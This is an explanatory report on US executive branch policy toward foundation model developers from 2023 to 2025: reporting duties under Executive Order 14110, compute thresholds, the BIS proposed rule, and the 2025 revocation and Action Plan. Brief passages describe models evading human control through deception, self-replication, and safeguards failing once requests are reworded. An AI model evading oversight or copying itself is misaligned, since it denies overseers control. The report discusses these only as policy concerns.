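# US executive branch policy on the obligations of foundation model developers, 2023 to 2025

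## What the 2023 executive order required of developers

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the first binding executive branch policy on what companies that train the largest AI models owe the federal government. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from those companies on their training plans, security measures and safety tests. In 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed companies and proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The two administrations disagreed about how to divide responsibility between those who build a general-purpose model and those who put it to a particular use.

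### Foundation models and two ways to regulate them

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own and serves as the base for many task-specific systems. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Users could get GPT-3 to do a new task just by describing it in a prompt, an ability nobody had trained it for or expected.

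The category's boundaries are imprecise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, suggests that training data count as broad when they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. A general web crawl qualifies, unlike a set of weather records. Language models clearly suit many tasks, while a model that only generates music suits far fewer.

Unlike a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays, the developer of a foundation model does not know even roughly who will use it and for what. Customers adapt the model to their own purposes, and so can strangers if the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters). Bommasani and colleagues observed that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about a model that could end up in any number of unforeseen systems. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*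 (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, puts the same difficulty first in its list of challenges, noting that developers cannot easily anticipate misuse in fields they never considered. The institute is part of the Commerce Department and is now called CAISI.

Governments can regulate both the developers and the users of AI. Developers' duties apply when they build or release a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it. Rules on use apply to what a person, firm or agency does with AI in a particular setting, such as hiring, lending or medicine.

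The case for developer duties begins with the fact that every system built on a defective model inherits the defect. The developer also knows the most about the model's design and controls its initial release. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute also provided support for the opposing view. Misuse risk depends on an attacker's motives and resources as much as on the model, and serious attacks often need physical equipment that no model provides, so controls on dangerous materials may be more effective. The strength of the case for developer duties depends largely on the kind of harm. A biased hiring tool causes harm in one setting, where the employer is already accountable under the law. Someone who wants help with a pathogen already intends to break the law, so another rule about use is unlikely to deter them, and the developer is one of the few parties that could discover the dangerous capability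 early.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind a private company only through a power that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president, and a later president can revoke it by signing another order. A statute passed by Congress can bind any company or person directly. An agency rule can also bind the public, but the agency needs a statute that authorizes it and must usually publish a proposal and consider comments first.

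Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require the developer reports. This 1950 law lets the president, among other things, demand information from industry for national defense. Whether it authorized the reporting requirement was later disputed. Under the customary limits in Section 13, agencies had to act within existing law and available funds, and nobody gained a right to sue over the order. The order's definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulators, so Biden could only "encourage" bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission to act.

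Leading AI companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and the order created a legal duty covering some of the same areas.

### Which models the order covered

Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" through five elements:

- The model learned from broad data, as in the Stanford definition.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns from unlabeled material, for example by predicting a missing word. The adverb makes this a typical feature and not a strict condition.
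- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters. The order gives no exact figure. The floor leaves out small specialized models, although the U.S. AI Safety Institute later noted that people can misuse many of those in harmful ways too.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

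The fifth element matters most, and the order illustrates it with three dangers. The first is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. The third is a model that permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. Unlike the other two, this danger can arise from the model's own conduct without a malicious user. The order introduces the list with "such as", so other dangers could also qualify.

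Under the definition's closing clause, a model qualified even if its developer had added technical safeguards meant to keep users away from the unsafe capabilities. A chatbot that refused every question about nerve agents still counted if the underlying model could answer them well. The clause has a reasonable technical basis. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described safeguards as often brittle, because a model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords the request or adds text to it. Where a developer has published the weights, others can remove the safeguards altogether. Section 4.6 cited that risk, alongside the benefits of open weights for innovation, and directed Commerce to consult the public on such models and report to the president.

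### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The word "potential" matters, because nobody can establish what a model is able to do before it exists. Companies had to supply three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

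1. Current and planned activities to train, develop or produce such models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections that guard the training process against sophisticated threats.
2. Who owns and who possesses the weights, and what the company does to protect them. A thief who copies the weights has the model.
3. The results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws or dangerous capabilities, together with the measures the company took to meet safety objectives.

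The tests in the third item were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency. That guidance did not yet exist, so the order set an interim list. Until NIST finished, companies had to include the results of any red-team testing they had done on four topics:

- whether the model lowers the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
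- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them;
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

The list only partly matches the three dangers in the definition. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes self-replication and tool use instead of deception.

The interim clause required the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted." On its plain meaning, a company that had run no tests on these topics had nothing to report, and the clause did not require it to run any. NIST also worked slowly, and its AI Safety Institute was still seeking comments on the second draft of its misuse guidelines in January 2025, the month the order ended. The interim list therefore probably mattered for longer than its drafters intended.

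Section 4.2(a)(ii) separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. This requirement covered individuals and organizations of all kinds, including universities and companies, whether or not they trained a model on the cluster.

### The interim thresholds

Commerce, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, was to define the technical conditions that would trigger these duties and to keep them current. In the meantime three numbers applied:

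- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in a single data center with networking above 100 gigabits per second.

Some online copies of the order omit the superscript formatting, so 10^26, 10^23 and 10^20 appear as "1026", "1023" and "1020". The Federal Register (2023) text shows the exponents. Reading "1026" literally would make the threshold too low by a factor of about 10^23.

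A common approximation shows what the figures mean in practice. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is a little over a third of the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model under the interim test. Doubling both numbers, to 800 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, quadruples the total to 1.44 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. A model the size of GPT-3 would have needed about 95 trillion tokens to reach it.

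The reporting threshold for clusters covered facilities that could train a reportable general model in roughly a month. Real training runs never reach a cluster's theoretical maximum, but at 40% utilization, a cluster at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reaches 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At that rate, it would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes.

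The interim thresholds did not fully match the definition in section 3(k), so while they applied, reporting depended more on training compute than on the definition's wording about dangerous capabilities. A model with 20 billion parameters could satisfy every element of the definition, yet it would have to train on more than 800 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The lower threshold covered "any model" trained mainly on biological sequences, and such a model with 5 billion parameters would pass it after about 3.4 trillion tokens, although its data would be too narrow and its size too small to meet the definition.

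Compute is useful in practice as a trigger because a developer can calculate it from its own plans before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it is a rough measure of danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute included compute among factors that are sometimes useful heuristics but have limited precision and an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities.

Section 4.2(c) also used the 10^26 figure. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. For this section, Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks.

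### What the duty left out

Section 4.2(a) did not require developers to hold a license or obtain approval before releasing a model. A company could report alarming test results, describe its mitigations and release the model the next day without breaching the reporting duty. Section 4.4 left open the possibility of further requirements, but it only asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that carry weapons risks.

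Developers had to report what a model could do in testing and how they protected it, both of which they could know. They did not have to predict particular uses, such as which hospitals or landlords would adopt the model, or answer to the Commerce Department for what those customers did with it.

### How the order treated use

For the customers, Biden relied mostly on law that was already there. Section 2(e) lays down that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". The later sections assign the work by sector:

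- The Attorney General was to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights law where AI plays a part in discrimination.
- The Department of Labor was to publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all hours worked.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development was to explain how the Fair Housing Act and credit-reporting law apply to software that screens tenants.
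- The Department of Health and Human Services was to set up a program to track clinical errors that result from AI in healthcare.

Section 8 also encouraged independent regulators to clarify that the firms they supervise must conduct due diligence on third-party AI services and monitor them. Under that approach, a bank that buys a credit model from an outside supplier remains responsible for checking it.

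The most detailed requirements covered the federal government's own use of AI. Section 10.1(b) required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to write rules. OMB issued them in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By December 1, 2024, agencies had to apply a set of minimum practices to AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. AI fell into this category if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects. An agency that used one language model both to edit internal memos and to judge benefit claims would have to apply the practices only when judging claims.

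Before using such a system, an agency had to complete an impact assessment that stated its intended purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality. The agency also had to test the system in conditions close to actual use and have officials outside the development team review the results. Where AI affected rights, the agency also had to notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, offer a human review and a way to opt out. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024) gave the examples of airports, where travelers could decline face recognition without losing their place in line, and federal healthcare, where a human would oversee AI tools that support critical diagnoses.

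The sharpest contrast with section 4.2 is the phrase "intended purpose", because an agency can state the purpose of each system it runs, but the developer of the underlying model usually cannot. M-24-10 affected developers only indirectly. OMB encouraged agencies to include testing requirements, including red-team results, in contracts for generative AI, especially for dual-use foundation models. An agency without access to a model's code or data could test the model by querying the service, or by sending the vendor test data and collecting the results.

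The memorandum exempted national security systems and allowed an agency's chief AI officer to waive a required practice if following it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. It also set no rules for anyone outside government, since OMB excluded agencies' regulation of non-agency uses from its scope. Private landlords and employers were covered only by older statutes and any guidance the departments issued.

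### Why the administration acted on both

Section 1 of the order commits the administration to governing "the development and use of AI" together, on the ground that AI reflects "the people who build it, the people who use it" and the data it is built on. It also attributes nearly every harm it lists, from fraud and discrimination to risks to national security, to "irresponsible use". Taken alone, that attribution would support regulating the use of AI but not its developers.

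Section 2(a) gives the reason for placing obligations on developers as well as deployers. It calls for testing and mitigating risks from AI systems "before they are put to use", and names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. Only the developer can do much of that testing, because nobody else has the model at that stage. Section 2(d) covers hiring, housing and healthcare, where the harm comes from decisions about individual people, and calls for holding "those developing and deploying AI" to standards against unlawful discrimination. In practice, the order required developers to report to the government and left discrimination mainly to the agencies that already policed it.

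Neither section explicitly explains that division, and the order does not estimate what the reports would cost or prevent. Section 2(a) does promise to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits". Requiring developers to report, without giving the government power to block a release, was a fairly cautious way to keep that promise.

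## The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly reporting rule

The order gave the Commerce Department until January 28, 2024 to start requiring reports from developers. On January 26, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey the same day at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). She said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data, according to a tracker of the order kept by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

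Little is publicly known about which companies answered the survey. Stanford HAI noted that Commerce had not named the companies required to comply, and at the end of May 2024 it still rated the requirement "in progress". BIS later mentioned "companies that completed the survey", so some did, but it did not say which ones or how many.

The survey's questions are a little easier to reconstruct because SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, commented on them in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). SIIA asked BIS to refine the survey's performance benchmarks and its questions about dangerous-capability tests, and to allow more nuance on "pauses" in development and the role of outside evaluators. The survey therefore probably covered all four subjects.

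The 2024 survey may have missed some owners of large computing clusters. The White House announced on January 29, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), that companies now had to report clusters as well as models. But BIS described the survey's recipients as model developers, which would have excluded a university or cloud company that owned a large cluster but did not plan to develop its own model.

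A single survey also could not satisfy the order, which required information "on an ongoing basis". BIS called the 2024 survey a "pilot survey" when it proposed a permanent system in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS published the proposed rule on September 11 (Federal Register, 2024) and allowed a month for comments, but never put the rule into force.

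### One developer's path through the procedure

Under the proposed rule, a U.S. company that plans in March to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August would have to email BIS by April 15 with a notice of every "applicable activity" it plans up to October 15. Applicable activities are training runs above 10^26 operations and the acquisition or development of clusters above the size threshold. The notice would only have to identify each activity.

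BIS then sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS finds the filing incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it, and another 14 days each time BIS finds it still incomplete. If BIS asks for clarification of an answer, the company has seven days to respond and can request more time. The proposal mentions extensions only for these clarifications.

On July 15 the company files its next notice, which covers the period to January 15. The company reports the August run again because each notice covers the next six months and notices are due every three months. The procedure does not require the company to wait for BIS before it starts training.

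A company must also keep reporting after its applicable activities end. If it reports its last applicable activity on October 15, it must confirm that it has nothing to report on each of the next seven quarterly dates, the last of which falls 21 months later. After that, it need not report again until it plans another large training run or computing cluster.

### What BIS would ask

BIS's questions had to address four topics. The first three repeat the order's list: training activities and their protection, the ownership and security of the weights, and red-team results with the safety measures that followed. The fourth is "other information" about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

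BIS attributed all four topics to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but that section contains only three. The notice is also inconsistent, since it refers a few lines later to "obligations 1–3". The error may not have mattered legally if the DPA allowed BIS to ask the extra questions anyway, but it mattered to companies because they could know their deadlines a year ahead and still not know what they would have to disclose. The fourth topic is open-ended, and BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the list.

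METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, supported the rule in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). But it noted that BIS had left the order's four named hazards, including biological weapons and self-replication, out of the binding text on red-team testing and mentioned them only in the explanation. METR wanted them restored. It also pointed out an awkward phrase about mitigations "to improve performance on these red-team tests". Better performance on a test of how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon means the model is more dangerous.

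BIS promised to treat the answers as business confidential under section 705 of the DPA, which bars disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. That protection helps explain why little is known about the January survey.

### Differences from the order

The proposal changed several of the order's interim terms:

| | Executive order | BIS proposal |
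|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run above 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | The same, "without sparsity" |

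Two of the cluster changes, the higher networking threshold and the phrase "without sparsity", exclude some facilities. The phrase has this effect because chipmakers often advertise a higher speed that their chips reach only by skipping zeros. Another change, dropping the single-site condition, could bring in clusters that span several buildings.

The reporting trigger for models is also broader than the questions. A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model for driving trucks would have to notify BIS. Nearly all of the listed topics concern dual-use foundation models, so much of the questionnaire might not apply to that company, though BIS could still ask about "activities or risks" under the fourth topic.

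The change from "model" to "training run" created a further uncertainty. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a language model on text and another 4 × 10^25 to refine it by reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, above the order's threshold. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", and if each stage is a separate process, neither would trigger reporting. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, criticized this definition in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), but because it worried that the rule might cover too much.

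### Burden and timing

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all divided the 5,000 hours by 15, got 333 hours per company, and called it too low. The Chamber's comment, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), treated 333 hours as the maximum per company. If the total is fixed, 333 hours is the minimum average, since five companies would average 1,000 hours each.

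None of the three offered its own estimate, but the Chamber said a report would take time from staff in computing infrastructure, modeling, red-team testing, customer forecasting and legal teams. That is plausible, but even at ten times BIS's average, the work would occupy fewer than two full-time employees, a small burden for companies of this size. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored regulation, made a similar point in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), calling compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of building large models.

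The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted two a year. An annual notice covering only the next six months would leave half of each year's plans unreported, so BIS would also have had to lengthen the planning horizon. Twice-yearly notices would cover the full year but miss more changes of plan than quarterly ones.

Quarterly notices could also miss large training runs. If a company decided on April 16 to start a large run on May 1, its next notice would be due on July 15. A cluster just at the size threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical maximum, completes 10^26 operations in about a month, so the run could be over before BIS heard about it. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warned that companies might time risky runs to begin just after a report. It proposed that they disclose unplanned runs promptly, for example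 within one business week. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, asked for the same deadline when a model shows unforeseen dangerous capabilities.

The trade associations had a stronger case when they asked for clarity on whether a company must keep reporting a cluster that it had already reported and was still running. "Acquiring" or "developing" a cluster describes an event, which suggests that the company need not keep reporting it, but BIS also wrote of companies continuing to file for as long as they met the requirements.

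Industry and safety groups agreed that email was a poor way to send such material. SIIA objected to sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another, since an intruder in the inbox would have both. METR asked for end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy asked for an encrypted file-sharing platform. The trade associations also wanted BIS to address requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and CCIA and the Chamber asked for an outright exemption.

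Commenters disagreed more about how far BIS should trust a company's own account. Chaudhry wanted raw red-team data, because averages can hide a single important result. Chaudhry also wanted anonymized profiles of the testers and a confidential channel for employees. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS also asked for a voluntary route for employees and outsiders. SIIA wanted BIS to collect less data, limited to what national security required.

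SIIA argued that many safeguards belong partly in the model and partly in the application that someone builds on it. A developer can describe the filters in its own chatbot but may know little about those in a customer's product. BIS planned to question only the developer, so the reports would probably have described a model's capabilities better than the protections for its eventual users.

### Compute as a trigger

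The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, accepted that the government needed information about the industry but objected to how BIS chose which companies would have to report. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the center argued that compute is a poor measure of risk because some models that use a lot of it are harmless, while a more efficient model could be more dangerous. It proposed performance thresholds that would change as models improved.

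MIRI agreed with much of this criticism. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10^26 operations in September 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, well below the reporting threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it extra tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. MIRI still favored compute as the best measure available. Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, took much the same view but wanted BIS to modify or replace the thresholds as soon as possible. It warned that biological models far below the thresholds could be just as dangerous, which made the unspecified "separate survey" a weakness in the proposal.

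Performance thresholds have a serious drawback under this rule, because notices were due up to six months before there was a model to test. A developer would have to predict the model's performance and decide for itself whether it was about to build something dangerous. SIIA also described benchmarks as imperfect proxies that developers might game. The proposal used both kinds of evidence, since developers had to answer if they passed a compute threshold, and their answers had to include red-team results. The center's criticism is therefore strongest for efficient models that never reach the compute threshold. It is weak for harmless models that do, because their developers would only have had some extra paperwork.

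The order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly but did not specify whether to raise or lower them. MIRI expected that BIS would have to lower them as algorithms improved. BIS, however, observed that updates might limit the number of additional companies covered, which implies raising them.

BIS said in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but that soon changed. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. With a fixed threshold, a rule written for a handful of companies could have become fairly broad.

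Another difficulty, the Center for Data Innovation pointed out, was that questions about who "owns" or "possesses" the weights make little sense for an openly released model that many volunteers built and anyone can download. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency, had published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the study the order requested. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the ability to act if they grew.

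### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information and require reports as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. BIS had long used it to survey industries. One recent survey under it examined how much critical U.S. supply chains depended on older types of chips from Chinese companies.

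BIS tied foundation models to defense by arguing that military suppliers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI and could improve their products with foundation models. It said the government therefore needed to know who was building these models and whether to encourage more development. The government also needed to know whether an enemy could disable or manipulate the models, and whether they were reliable, since a model that behaves unpredictably in a weapon can kill people. Finally, BIS wanted warning of capabilities that adversaries might use against the United States.

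Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that the order went beyond the act. The act grants the power to collect information for its own purposes, which Mehra read as securing goods and services critical to national defense. Past presidents had used the DPA for tangible needs such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and the order's concerns included bias, fraud and lost jobs. Mehra also thought the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation than support for defense production. A court might demand a clear "nexus" between the reports and the act's purposes, or hesitate to find such an important power in general language.

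The argument about purpose is weaker than it looks because Mehra took the references to fraud, bias and labeling from the order's opening sections. The reporting section has a narrower aim, "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The authority for industry studies does not mention a shortage either, and BIS could hardly assess an industry's capabilities if it had to wait for a crisis. Mehra conceded that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign threats. Much of what BIS wanted to ask about stolen weights and cyberattacks is close to that kind of disclosure.

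BIS's case was weaker for some of the other questions. Industry studies usually end, but these reports would have continued for as long as a company trained large models. Testing whether a model can copy itself is also only loosely connected to supplying equipment to the armed forces, unless a supplier plans to use that model. A court could well have upheld the general survey but questioned its more peripheral parts, especially the open-ended fourth topic. The order ended before any court ruled on it.

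Even on BIS's reading, section 705 would not have let the government restrict what models a company could build or release. It authorizes the government to demand reports, inspect records and take testimony, and a company that willfully refuses to comply commits a crime.

Any restriction would have needed another source of authority. Title I of the DPA lets the president prioritize defense contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities, so a president might try to claim a developer's computing capacity for defense work. But the act limits control over the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defense, a description that fits software poorly because anyone with a copy can duplicate it. The president could use the act's powers over foreign investment to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a developer, but not to stop the developer from releasing its model.

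Reports could still have led to restrictions under other laws. The law firm Dorsey (2024) advised that the rule did not itself restrict anything, but that the information it collected could be used in later regulation of cross-border AI activity. This was a realistic prospect because BIS also administers export controls.

Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said in an interview carried by SecurityWeek in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The proposed rule gave the government no way to enforce that. CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research center, proposed that Congress fill this gap by writing the reporting duty into law and adding a power, perhaps a temporary one, to halt a dangerous model. The Center for AI Policy also urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. When Biden left office, Congress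 had neither written the reporting duty into law nor created a power to halt dangerous models.

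## The 2025 revocation and America's AI Action Plan

Because Congress had never written the reporting duty into law, President Trump could end it by executive order on his first day in office. A second order three days later began the process of replacing it, and America's AI Action Plan set out the new approach in July 2025. Under the plan, the government would test the most capable models with their developers' cooperation.

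### Two January orders

On January 20, Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which repealed many Biden directives at once. In the White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump put the total at 78 orders and memoranda. The January 20 text opens with complaints about diversity programs and border policy.

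On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt with AI alone. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this goal. He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and gave OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

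Executive Order 14179 did not revoke the 2023 order, although people often credit it with doing so. The mistake is easy to make because section 1 contains the words "this order revokes certain existing AI policies", but section 5 treats the 2023 order as already revoked. Trump added to the confusion in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), by writing that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179.

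### What ended and what survived

The instruction for the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers and cluster owners ended immediately, as did the interim compute thresholds. From January 20, 2025, no executive order required developers to report to the government.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explained that the revocation nullified the order but did not address what agencies had already done under it. M-24-10, OMB's rules for agencies' own use of AI, therefore stayed in force until OMB replaced it in April. For other agency actions, Executive Order 14179 required Trump's advisers and the agencies to identify any that might obstruct the new policy. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed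 in the meantime.

The BIS proposal for quarterly reports had never bound anyone, so there was no duty to repeal. A November 2024 copy of the policy database AGORA listed the rule as not finalized, and FR Tracker, a site that pairs proposed rules with final ones, showed no final rule in February 2026. BIS does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal either, and the proposal seems to have lapsed. BIS had cited the 2023 order as part of its authority, so it would need to rewrite at least the legal justification, and probably the thresholds, before reviving the rule.

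Trump withdrew Biden's instruction to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but the Act itself was unaffected because a president cannot repeal a statute. Section 705 still allowed the president to demand information from industry, so Trump or a later president could order similar reports again.

The power depends on Congress renewing it. Only a few of the act's provisions are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and section 705 is not one of them. The act lapsed from October into November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so for several weeks the government could not have used section 705 to question developers. Congress then extended the act to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It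 was presumably still in force after that, because CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported new plans to use it in October 2026.

### What the Action Plan asked of developers

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote the Action Plan with David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The White House released it on July 23, 2025. The plan consists of proposals and is limited to the federal government's existing tools, as CSET pointed out. It placed no new legal duty on any developer.

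The three officials accused Biden's order of having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", in the text that AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). They were objecting to what might come next. The reporting duty itself was light, but Biden had also asked for recommendations on regulating models that carry weapons risks, so the fear that reports would lead to stricter rules had some basis. The officials gave no estimate of what the reports had cost.

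America's AI Action Plan said that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. According to the plan, foreign adversaries will probably soon have systems with similar risks, because American models lead the field. It therefore recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

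Under Biden's order, a developer ran its own tests and had to report the results. Under the plan, government experts would test the model themselves and could learn more than they would from a company's report. Some of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified, so a developer could not easily run the same tests alone. But a developer can decline to take part, and the plan has no penalty or fallback if it does. The plan's list of risks to evaluate also omits self-replication, which Biden's order had named as a subject for red-team reports. The nearest equivalent is a proposed research program on AI interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Department's research agency DARPA.

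America's AI Action Plan said that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". It supported open models because startups can adapt them freely, businesses can run them without sending sensitive data to a vendor, and academics can study the weights. It also aimed to make American open models global standards. To promote open models, it proposed making computing power easier for startups and academics to obtain and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt the models.

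Biden's Commerce Department had also declined to restrict open weights, so this was a smaller change than it might seem. But leaving release to the developer makes the timing of government tests more important. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, warned that nobody could realistically recall a published model that can automate catastrophic cyberattacks. An evaluation completed after the weights are public can help the government prepare its defenses, but it cannot prevent attackers from getting the model.

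The plan was stricter about political bias, calling for the government to contract only with developers of large language models "who ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias". On the same day, Trump signed an order to carry this out, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Friedler (2025), in *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, called the provision "remarkably heavy-handed" for a document mostly about removing regulation, and argued that the government should neither prohibit nor require particular content. In the same collection, Nicol Turner Lee doubted that any model could meet the standard, because developers' values and the biases in online data shape what it learns.

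The procurement requirement applies to how a company builds its model, regardless of how an agency later uses it. A government can reasonably set requirements for products it buys, and developers that do not want federal contracts can ignore this one. For companies that want the contracts, it is in practice a developer obligation, and they are unlikely to train one model for the government and another for everyone else.

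### What it asked of those who use AI

Like Biden, Trump's advisers relied mainly on existing law to govern particular uses of AI. They wanted regulators to explore using evaluations when applying that law, and NIST to publish guidelines to help federal agencies test their own systems. They also proposed "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies could test AI tools under agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission if they agreed to share the results.

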